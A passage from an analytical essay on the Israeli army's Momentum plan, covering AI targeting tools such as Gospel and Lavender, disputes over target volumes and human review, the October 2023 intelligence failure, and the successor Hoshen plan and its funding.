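The baseline of 50 targets a year is also doubtful. In the translation of the same interview in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Kochavi says there "were times" when the IDF created 50 a year, which suggests a low point rather than an average. The IDF struck 3,400 targets in Gaza in the operation that began in 2008, which would have taken 68 years to prepare at 50 a year.

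The number of staff also affects output. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50–100 targets in 300 days. At that rate, 300 people, roughly the directorate's strength in 2023, would produce 2.5 to 5 a day without AI. Kochavi's figure of 100 a day is 20 to 40 times higher. AI may account for much of the difference, but so may better sensors, wartime conditions and a lower threshold for which targets are worth pursuing. The Jerusalem Post reported that the directorate now had the resources to look for low-ranking Hamas members whom nobody would have pursued before.

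Other estimates of the gain are much smaller. In 2022, while still chief of staff, Kochavi said that the IDF now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two, a gain of 6 to 12 times, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. The Jerusalem Post put the directorate's output at about 100 approved targets in ten days, compared with ten before 2019. Mimran thought that Gospel and related systems could suggest around 200 targets in 10–12 days, at least 50 times the pace of his 20 officers, but suggested targets still need approval. A tenfold gain is probably the best estimate for the directorate's ordinary work, though it too rests on what the IDF told reporters.

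Although the IDF was finding targets faster, it did not at first strike them faster. The daily rates below are based on the numbers of targets struck in the larger Gaza operations, which +972 Magazine collected.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
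| War from October 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

On these counts, the IDF struck fewer targets a day in the 2021 war, which it called the "first AI war", than in 2012. JINSA claims the IDF hit at least as many targets in 2021 as in the whole of the 2014 war, but the table shows over three times as many targets struck in 2014. The two sources' figures may measure different things.

AI's share of the 2021 strikes is uncertain. Brumfiel attributes about 200 of the 1,500 targets to Gospel. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk cited by the Post that data science had helped hit 450. Kochavi's figures would give 550 if the machine ran for all 11 days. These estimates range from 13 to 37 per cent, though algorithms had also helped prepare some of the targets already in the bank. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that even with this help, the air force had no targets of military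 value left after ten days.

### The directorate in the Gaza war

When Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the directorate had several thousand targets in Gaza on file. Military Intelligence had never rehearsed a full war there, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, Kochavi's successor, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi said the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told Halevi to "bring down buildings".

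By early November the IDF had struck more than 12,000 targets. Ynetnews reported that the directorate was producing about 150 targets a day and had tripled its list since the war began. The Times of Israel reported about 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before, or roughly 170 a day. The directorate's programmers had also written an app, Benji, that assigned a bomb, missile or shell to each target. In one case a sensor detected an anti-tank crew aiming at Israeli soldiers and a fighter jet killed the crew within six minutes, which was the kind of cooperation Momentum's planners had wanted. By mid-December the IDF said it had struck over 22,000 targets, with up to 250 strikes a day.

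These targets did not necessarily all come from the directorate. The Washington Post writes that Gospel helped the IDF bomb 12,000 targets, but The Times of Israel gives 12,000 as the total struck by any means. In *Operational Targets* (2024), the IDF counted about 32,000 targets struck from the air by 2 April 2024, but only a little over 3,600 marked during the war through the directorate's target centre, or about 20 a day. At 150 a day, the directorate would have reached 3,600 in 24 days, so either its output fell steeply after the first weeks or the IDF was counting different things. If the 3,600 figure is right, targets that the directorate found during the war made up at most 11 per cent of those struck from the air.

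The number of targets also depended on what the IDF was willing to call a target. +972 Magazine cites IDF figures for the first five days of the war, in which 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. The magazine's sources said such strikes were meant to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The IDF said it had hit Hamas headquarters and other assets inside residential buildings. The IDF could find tower blocks without AI, so the number of these strikes reflects the commanders' policy more than the directorate's speed.

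### Did volume weaken scrutiny?

+972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, most of them unnamed. One who had worked in the directorate said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another said that a person looked over each target but did not need to spend much time on it. Gospel's recommendations included the homes of suspected junior operatives, and a strike on a home could kill the whole family.

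Abraham then reported that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, with little human oversight. Citing that investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported reviews as brief as 20 seconds and an error rate of 10 per cent among the people marked. How many of the wrongly marked people the IDF attacked depends on how many mistakes its analysts caught.

The Washington Post's sources described more varied checks. Reviewing a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the IDF reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another source said that sometimes the only check was that the target was male, which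 would not catch a man who had been wrongly marked.

The directorate could probably have spent far more than 20 seconds checking each target in its daily output. At 150 targets a day, five-hour reviews would take 750 hours of work, and a staff of 300 working 12-hour shifts has 3,600 hours a day, although many of the staff were not analysts and rejected candidates also take time. Reviewing a list of 30,000 names for five hours each, however, would occupy the whole staff for six weeks. Commanders who wanted to use such a list within days had to shorten the reviews.

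In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026), the IDF rejects the criticism. It says Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look, and the analyst must examine each suggestion independently. It describes Lavender as a database that helps organise intelligence on members of armed groups, and says a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. It adds that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites a passage in which Mimran and the law student Gal Dahan likewise describe the tools as a "very preliminary" stage.

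The IDF's and the soldiers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF is mostly describing its rules, while the soldiers are describing what some units did under pressure. A rule that an analyst must check each suggestion does not determine how long he spends on it or how often he rejects one.

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), Mimran and three co-authors say they think the phrase "mass assassination factory" wrongly describes Gospel, which commanders are free to ignore. But they warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially in heavy fighting. They also want states to review the legality of such tools before using them, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons and means of warfare. Israel is not a party to the protocol.

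More accurate software may not fix automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing the US Military Academy with the general public, cites earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its reviewers catch half the mistakes, so 5 per cent of its outputs are uncaught mistakes. If engineers cut the error rate to 6 per cent, but the reviewers trust the system more and catch only one mistake in six, the share of uncaught mistakes is still 5 per cent.

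Civilian deaths also depend on how many the commanders will accept. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. In the Gaza war the figure rose to about 15 for a low-ranking Hamas member, according to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies. The increase did not come from an algorithm. Sylvia argues that because the IDF watched Gaza so closely, its officers knew roughly how many people a strike would kill when they approved it.

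Ben Daniel, who calls Israel's campaign a genocide, gives AI a larger role. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. He argues that killing on this scale, with legal approval for each strike, would have been impossible without AI. The IDF replies that it assesses every strike individually, but this does not answer his objection, which concerns the strikes' combined toll. Still, his claim is too strong for the bombing as a whole, since Netanyahu was demanding strikes without approved targets and half of the early targets were power targets. It is more convincing for strikes on the homes of junior operatives, whom the IDF had rarely considered worth searching for.

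Defenders of the technology say that faster targeting saves lives by shortening wars. Blaise Misztal of JINSA made this argument to the Post. Guardian of the Walls, which lasted 11 days, is consistent with it, but the next war was in its fifteenth month when the Post published his remarks. A war's length depends at least as much on its aims as on the supply of targets, and in 2023 Israel aimed to destroy Hamas.

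The IDF reportedly used Gospel and Lavender again in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Ynetnews' *The first AI war?*, the IDF told Israeli reporters that senior officers reviewed each target individually. It has not published how often the systems are wrong, what share of their suggestions analysts reject, or whether strikes that began with an algorithm's suggestion killed more civilians than others. An internal audit found that one component, a language-processing tool, was less accurate than a human officer.

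Even the army may lack the records needed to compare analysts' findings with those of algorithms. Before 2021 it did not keep records of the targets it rejected, and a former senior officer told the Post that reports to top commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

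## How the plan was judged after October 2023

Kochavi handed over to Herzi Halevi in January 2023. Nine months later, on the morning of 7 October, Hamas fired a heavy barrage of rockets and mortars at Israel and used drones to knock out cameras and communications along the Gaza border. Hundreds of its elite Nukhba fighters broke through the fence at dozens of points. They overran the headquarters of the Gaza Division, attacked nearby communities and tried to ambush reinforcements at road junctions. *Can Terror Armies Be Tactically Defeated Through Ground Maneuver?* (2025), by Gal Perl, a researcher at the IDF's Dado Center, describes this sequence. By Israeli count, Hamas and its allies killed around 1,200 people (Connor, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*, 2025).

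Critics have since blamed Momentum for Israel being surprised by the October 2023 attack, for neglecting the ground forces and the border, and for promising a short war when the war turned out to be long. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

### The Turgeman committee

Eyal Zamir, who succeeded Halevi in March 2025, appointed a committee of experts under Sami Turgeman, a former head of Southern Command, to check the quality of 25 inquiries that the IDF had made into its own conduct. The committee interviewed about 80 officials but did not examine the army's dealings with ministers or other security agencies. In November 2025, it reported that five of the inquiries were so poor that the IDF needed to redo them, according to Bob, in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*.

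Israel National News lists the six causes that the committee identified:

1. The army's picture of Hamas did not match the real threat.
2. Military Intelligence did not understand the threat and gave no adequate warning.
3. Officers did not deal with "Jericho Wall", a Hamas plan for a mass ground invasion that the IDF already knew about.
4. The army's organisational and operational culture was flawed.
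5. The army's preparations persistently lagged behind its own definition of the threat.
6. Commanders made poor decisions and deployed their forces badly on the night before the attack.

The committee stressed that IDF units had collected high-quality intelligence that could have led to an alert and a significant response if officers had analysed it professionally.

None of the six causes mentions Momentum or technology. The decisions made on one night under Halevi have little to do with a five-year plan, and governments shared the belief that Hamas did not want a war. Jericho Wall counts more against Kochavi's command than against his plan. The General Staff discussed it on 27 July 2022, while Kochavi was chief of staff, and the head of the Operations Division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered preparations for a war based on it. Ynetnews reports that nobody acted on the order.

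The lag between threat and preparation is the cause most relevant to Momentum, because a multi-year plan is meant to close such gaps. Lappin (2025) reports in *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’* that Momentum's planners had called Hamas and Hezbollah "terror armies", yet the General Staff still failed to prepare for an attack by one.

### Technology and early warning

The army's enthusiasm for AI may also have contributed to the intelligence failure. The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation makes the most detailed case for this, and Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025) summarises it. Under Yossi Sariel and other commanders, Unit 8200 prioritised engineers, cut Arabic-language specialists, removed leaders who resisted AI and disbanded groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 per cent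 of its staff were in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders believed that the focus on AI had contributed significantly to the failure. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* reports that the Washington Post's sources also described the loss of a "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could easily brief top commanders.

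The argument is plausible because finding targets and warning of war are different jobs. Software can help find a launcher, but warning of an attack requires judging what Hamas's leaders intend, which takes good Arabic and long acquaintance with the people involved. An intelligence service that moves staff from warning to targeting will produce more targets but may understand its enemy less well. A former Unit 8200 official cited by Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suggested that the unit had strayed from analysis and put its effort into new technology and shared data. Data sharing was also one of Momentum's central aims.

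But a sergeant in Unit 8200, known as V, did warn that the attack was "no longer a plan only on paper". V wrote this to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior officers in late September or early October 2023, in an email quoted by the American research institute IDA. A lieutenant colonel answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The women who watched the border for the Combat Intelligence Collection Corps had also noticed signs of enemy activity well before the war. So junior soldiers could still see and report the danger, even if the old culture of warning had weakened. Their superiors did not believe them, and more Arabic specialists might not have changed that.

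Doron Avital, a former commander of the commando unit Sayeret Matkal, told Lappin that the army had come to depend on technology and had let basic routines lapse, such as the dawn alert, when soldiers in outposts stand ready at first light. A dawn alert does not depend on predicting an attack, so it might have helped on 7 October even after the intelligence had failed.

The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), an Israeli think tank, blames intelligence rather than technology in a paper published in Hebrew about three weeks into the war and in English 14 months later. JISS argues that the designers of the Gaza border defences expected small commando raids, and that the sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns suited that threat. In its view, if the IDF had foreseen an invasion by thousands of men, it would have sent more troops rather than improved the fence. Even a few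 days' notice would have let those troops ambush the attackers, who had no armour.

This distinction between technology and intelligence is too neat, since the IDF used some of its most advanced technology to gather intelligence. The paper concedes that Israeli intelligence relied entirely on intercepted signals and did not consider that Hamas could prepare a large operation without sending signals it could intercept. It also describes how commercial drones disabled the detection and automatic fire systems, so the defences were fragile as well as too few. The paper accepts that the IDF had neglected basic military principles but denies that technology was the reason.

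Reliance on technology probably worsened the misreading, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. Momentum is even less to blame, because the proportion of technical staff in Unit 8200 doubled over ten years, and the plan had been running for less than four of them.

### The border and the ground forces

The General Staff already knew about the threat of an invasion. In October 2020, Momentum's first year, Halevi, then head of Southern Command, wrote an article warning that Hamas and Hezbollah were planning ground offensives into Israel. He wrote that they would aim to cause damage, take prisoners and frighten the public, not to hold territory for long. JISS thinks he had mainly Hezbollah in mind. This is consistent with Perl's account, in which Northern Command had prepared extensively for Hezbollah's elite troops to seize positions and villages near the border, while Southern Command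 and the Gaza Division were not ready for a large invasion. The outposts around Gaza were hard to defend and did not protect the communities behind them.

The Turgeman committee found similar weaknesses higher up. The Operations Directorate had not prepared for a surprise war, the air force was not ready for low-altitude threats, and the army had let its regional defence system erode. Some of these weaknesses predated Momentum, but its planners wrote mostly about attacking the enemy on its own territory and gave much less attention to defending Israel's border with Gaza.

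In October 2025, Israel's Channel 13 broadcast Omri Assenheim's series *What Happened to the IDF?*, in which Kochavi gave his first interview since the war began. Haaretz's *A ‘Generation of Failure’ in Virtual Reality* (2025) discusses the interview at length. Kochavi called the IDF "an excellent army" that had recovered from 7 October and achieved decisive results in Lebanon and Iran. He denied relying too much on technology, saying that it had made the battlefield successes possible. He also denied neglecting the ground forces, saying that the IDF had always intended to send them deep into enemy territory.

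Shmuel Zakai and Moshe Tamir, who commanded the Gaza Division before and after Kochavi in the 2000s, disagreed. They said that the army had made the ground forces its lowest priority, and that neither the government nor the high command had intended to use them until the 7 October attack made it necessary. Zakai called the army's talk of sophisticated deterrence "nonsense" because the enemy did not understand it.

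Kochavi can cite the troops' performance in his defence. On the night of 26–27 October 2023 the IDF began its largest ground manoeuvre since 1982, and Perl thinks it took Gaza City with more speed and efficiency than many Western armies have shown in recent years. This shows that the troops could fight, but not that anyone had planned to send them. The IDF did not invade Gaza in Guardian of the Walls, the largest operation of Kochavi's term. Ministers ordered the 2023 invasion after the 7 October massacre had changed what the public would accept. Zakai and Tamir are therefore more persuasive about intentions, although ministers were as reluctant as generals to invade.

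It is harder to say whether Momentum deprived the ground forces of resources. Perl, citing Brigadier General Guy Hazut, writes that the army had neglected them for three decades, so Kochavi inherited most of the problem. He added an infantry division but also closed tank units. Perl also asks why the IDF had not trained infantry on a large scale to fight in tunnels, given what it learned in the 2014 Gaza war. That failure continued under several chiefs of staff, but Momentum was a chance to correct it.

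### A short and decisive war

In May 2021 the IDF bombed the "Metro", Hamas's tunnel network, and the new methods seemed to have worked. According to Haaretz, the army spent months presenting the bombing as a resounding victory that would end Hamas's hopes for its tunnels, but Hamas was still fighting from them years later. Haaretz suggests that the false claim of victory probably convinced Hamas's leaders, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, that the Israelis were living in a fantasy, and so led them to speed up their plans for the attack. It gives no evidence from Hamas for this. The IDF certainly misjudged the damage, and it needs accurate damage estimates because it measures victory by the capabilities it has destroyed.

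Perl works for the institution once headed by Eran Ortal, who explained the thinking behind Momentum. He took part in the war as a reservist in a paratroop brigade, and he wanted to know why the IDF had to keep fighting for places it had already taken. His brigade walked three kilometres into Gaza on the night of 28–29 October 2023 and attacked the town of Beit Hanoun at dawn. Over about two weeks it killed fighters and destroyed tunnels, command posts and weapons stores, then moved on. Other Israeli troops had to fight in the town again in August 2024 and January 2025. In September 2024 the IDF declared that it had defeated Hamas's Rafah Brigade, but by April 2025 it acknowledged that the brigade had not been defeated.

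His explanation is that a regular army tends to collapse under a crushing blow, while a terror army breaks up into small cells. Its fighters take off their uniforms, hide among civilians or underground, and pick up weapons that Hamas had stored across the battlefield. The attacker then has to stay, raid constantly and clear the area faster than the cells can recruit. The IDF managed the first blow but not the long campaign after it. The IDF began in northern Gaza instead of striking everywhere at once, released most of its reservists in early January 2024, and lacked the troops to hold what it had cleared.

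Some of Momentum's ideas are still valid under this analysis. Perl says that both stages need close fire support and a short time between detecting a target and firing on it, which Kochavi's networks were meant to provide. But fast strikes do not stop fighters from returning to a town after the soldiers leave.

He compares Gaza with two campaigns that he considers more successful.

| Campaign | Main means | Israel's aim | Result by June 2025, according to Perl |
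|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | Large ground manoeuvre with air support | Destroy Hamas's forces and end its rule | Hamas's brigades broke up, but the cells fought on |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Air strikes, sabotaged pagers, killing of commanders, limited ground manoeuvre | Defeat Hezbollah without dismantling it | Hezbollah lost most of its leaders and stopped fighting |
| Iran, June 2025 | Air strikes and covert operations, then American strikes | Damage Iran's nuclear and missile programmes | Iran was on the brink of defeat |

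The campaign in Lebanon looks most like the war that Momentum's planners had imagined. Within about a month Israel killed most of Hezbollah's leadership, and air strikes destroyed much of its arsenal of rockets and missiles. Perl argues that this worked because Hezbollah had become more like a regular army and so collapsed like one, because other groups in Lebanon pressed it to stop, and because Israel left it a way out. Hamas, by contrast, governed Gaza and was fighting for its survival. The difference in aims probably mattered at least as much as the difference in methods.

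It is also unclear how much Momentum contributed to the success. Haaretz credits Kochavi for his part in the preparations, but the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, carried out the pager operation. Perl describes the ground manoeuvre in Lebanon as rigid, predictable and slow, and warns against relying on the air force or the "intelligence-strike complex" alone.

One part of Perl's verdict on Lebanon and Iran has held up poorly, because Israel fought Iran again in 2026. By that August, the war had gone on for three years without Israel fully closing any front, according to Nitzan Cohen's *Israel plans $133B military buildup, but who will pay?* (2026). Perl's definition of a military decision requires only that the enemy is unlikely to recover during the same war, and he accepts that its effects are temporary unless a government builds on them. Momentum's planners had promised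 more, since they wanted to end the cycle of repeated rounds of fighting.

The pre-war sceptics were right about much of what they said. Gabi Siboni's phrase "PR stunt" was too harsh, because the army used the networks and the target software in the war, but he was right that such changes take many years. Eado Hecht's complaint that the doctrine was mostly marketing fits Gaza, where Perl found the army fighting slowly and with heavy firepower, but fits the opening weeks in Lebanon much less well. Jean-Loup Samaan had doubted that Israel could find the launchers and tunnels. It found many of Hezbollah's rockets, but not enough of Hamas's tunnels.

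Later events best supported Samaan's other objection, that Israel would need to control when a war started and stopped. Israel chose when to escalate in Lebanon in 2024 and when to attack Iran in 2025, but in Gaza, Hamas chose when the war started and could refuse to stop. Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel who served on the inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war, went further than the other critics. He told Lappin that the IDF had never really given up its doctrine of deterrence, and that officers thought in terms of "target banks" instead of planning how to defeat the enemy as a whole.

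### Hoshen, the successor plan

In January 2026 Zamir presented Hoshen, the multi-year plan for 2026–2030. He put it under Hidai Zilberman, the general who had explained Momentum's changes to the press as IDF spokesman. Levaton's *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* reports that the government told the army to assume NIS 350 billion over ten years, and possibly more, depending on future arrangements with the United States. The Jerusalem Post reported that Hoshen would use half of this. That comes to NIS 35 billion a year, nearly nine times the extra NIS 4 billion a year the army had hoped for under Momentum, though much of it must replace what the war used up.

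Hoshen keeps much of Kochavi's programme. Levaton lists multi-domain operations, especially by ground forces, along with data, AI, robots and autonomous vehicles, and adds space as a domain for combat. Zamir also decided to keep and expand the Ghost unit to serve as a "technological engine" for the whole army, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir holds meeting with General Staff Forum on building IDF*.

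The reversals concern defence and the size of the army. Hoshen calls for fortified borders that can stop an infiltration and for readiness for a surprise war, as the Turgeman committee had recommended. In 2026 the IDF formed the 38th Division from its training schools, including those for officers, tank crews and combat engineers. It is also setting up new reserve brigades. A ministerial committee approved more than NIS 5 billion to speed up production of tanks and armoured carriers, which the defence minister said the war had proved critical (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel Defense Procurement Committee Approves Approximately $1.5B Plan*). The air force still gets the larger share of the early purchases. The first step in the ten-year build-up was a order worth tens of billions of shekels for two fighter squadrons (Israel Ministry of Defense, *IDF to Receive Two New Fighter Squadrons*,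 2026).

Funding is again the weak point. Ministers set the 2026 defence budget at NIS 112 billion, though the IDF wanted about 140 billion, according to Ynetnews' *Finance Ministry wins budget battle after IDF sought 140 billion shekels*. In July, Globes reported, a ministerial committee approved NIS 70 billion of purchases without knowing how to pay for them. By August, Cohen reported, the 2026 budget had reached a record NIS 184 billion, and the ten-year build-up had grown to nearly NIS 400 billion with no identified source of funding. The army proposed leaving decisions on NIS 100 billion of the build-up to the next government.

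Most of the extra money went to fighting rather than to Hoshen. In September the IDF was about NIS 40 billion short of what it needed for operations and new equipment, according to Yehoshua (*IDF warned Netanyahu of looming budget crisis for a year*, 2026). Defence officials warned that arms factories might have to stop production lines. That month the Knesset's Finance Committee moved nearly NIS 15 billion to defence, little more than a third of the gap (The Yeshiva World, *BILLIONS MORE FOR DEFENSE*, 2026).

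Like Momentum, Hoshen also lacks the foundation of an approved national security concept, a formal statement of what the armed forces are for. In November 2025 the State Comptroller of Israel (2025) counted six attempts to adopt such a concept and found that no cabinet had ever approved one.

By then the larger army was also wearing out its soldiers. In November 2026 the IDF announced that combat reservists would serve at most 58 days in 2027, down from an average of about 90 in recent years. *IDF overhaul* (Kempinski, 2026) reported that it would withdraw several battalions from the fronts but keep more troops there than before 7 October. Some units had missed so much training that their skills had suffered. Regular units are therefore due to get eight weeks of training in 2027 if the fighting does not flare up again, according to *IDF plans to cut reserve duty and expand training in 2027*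 (i24NEWS, 2026).
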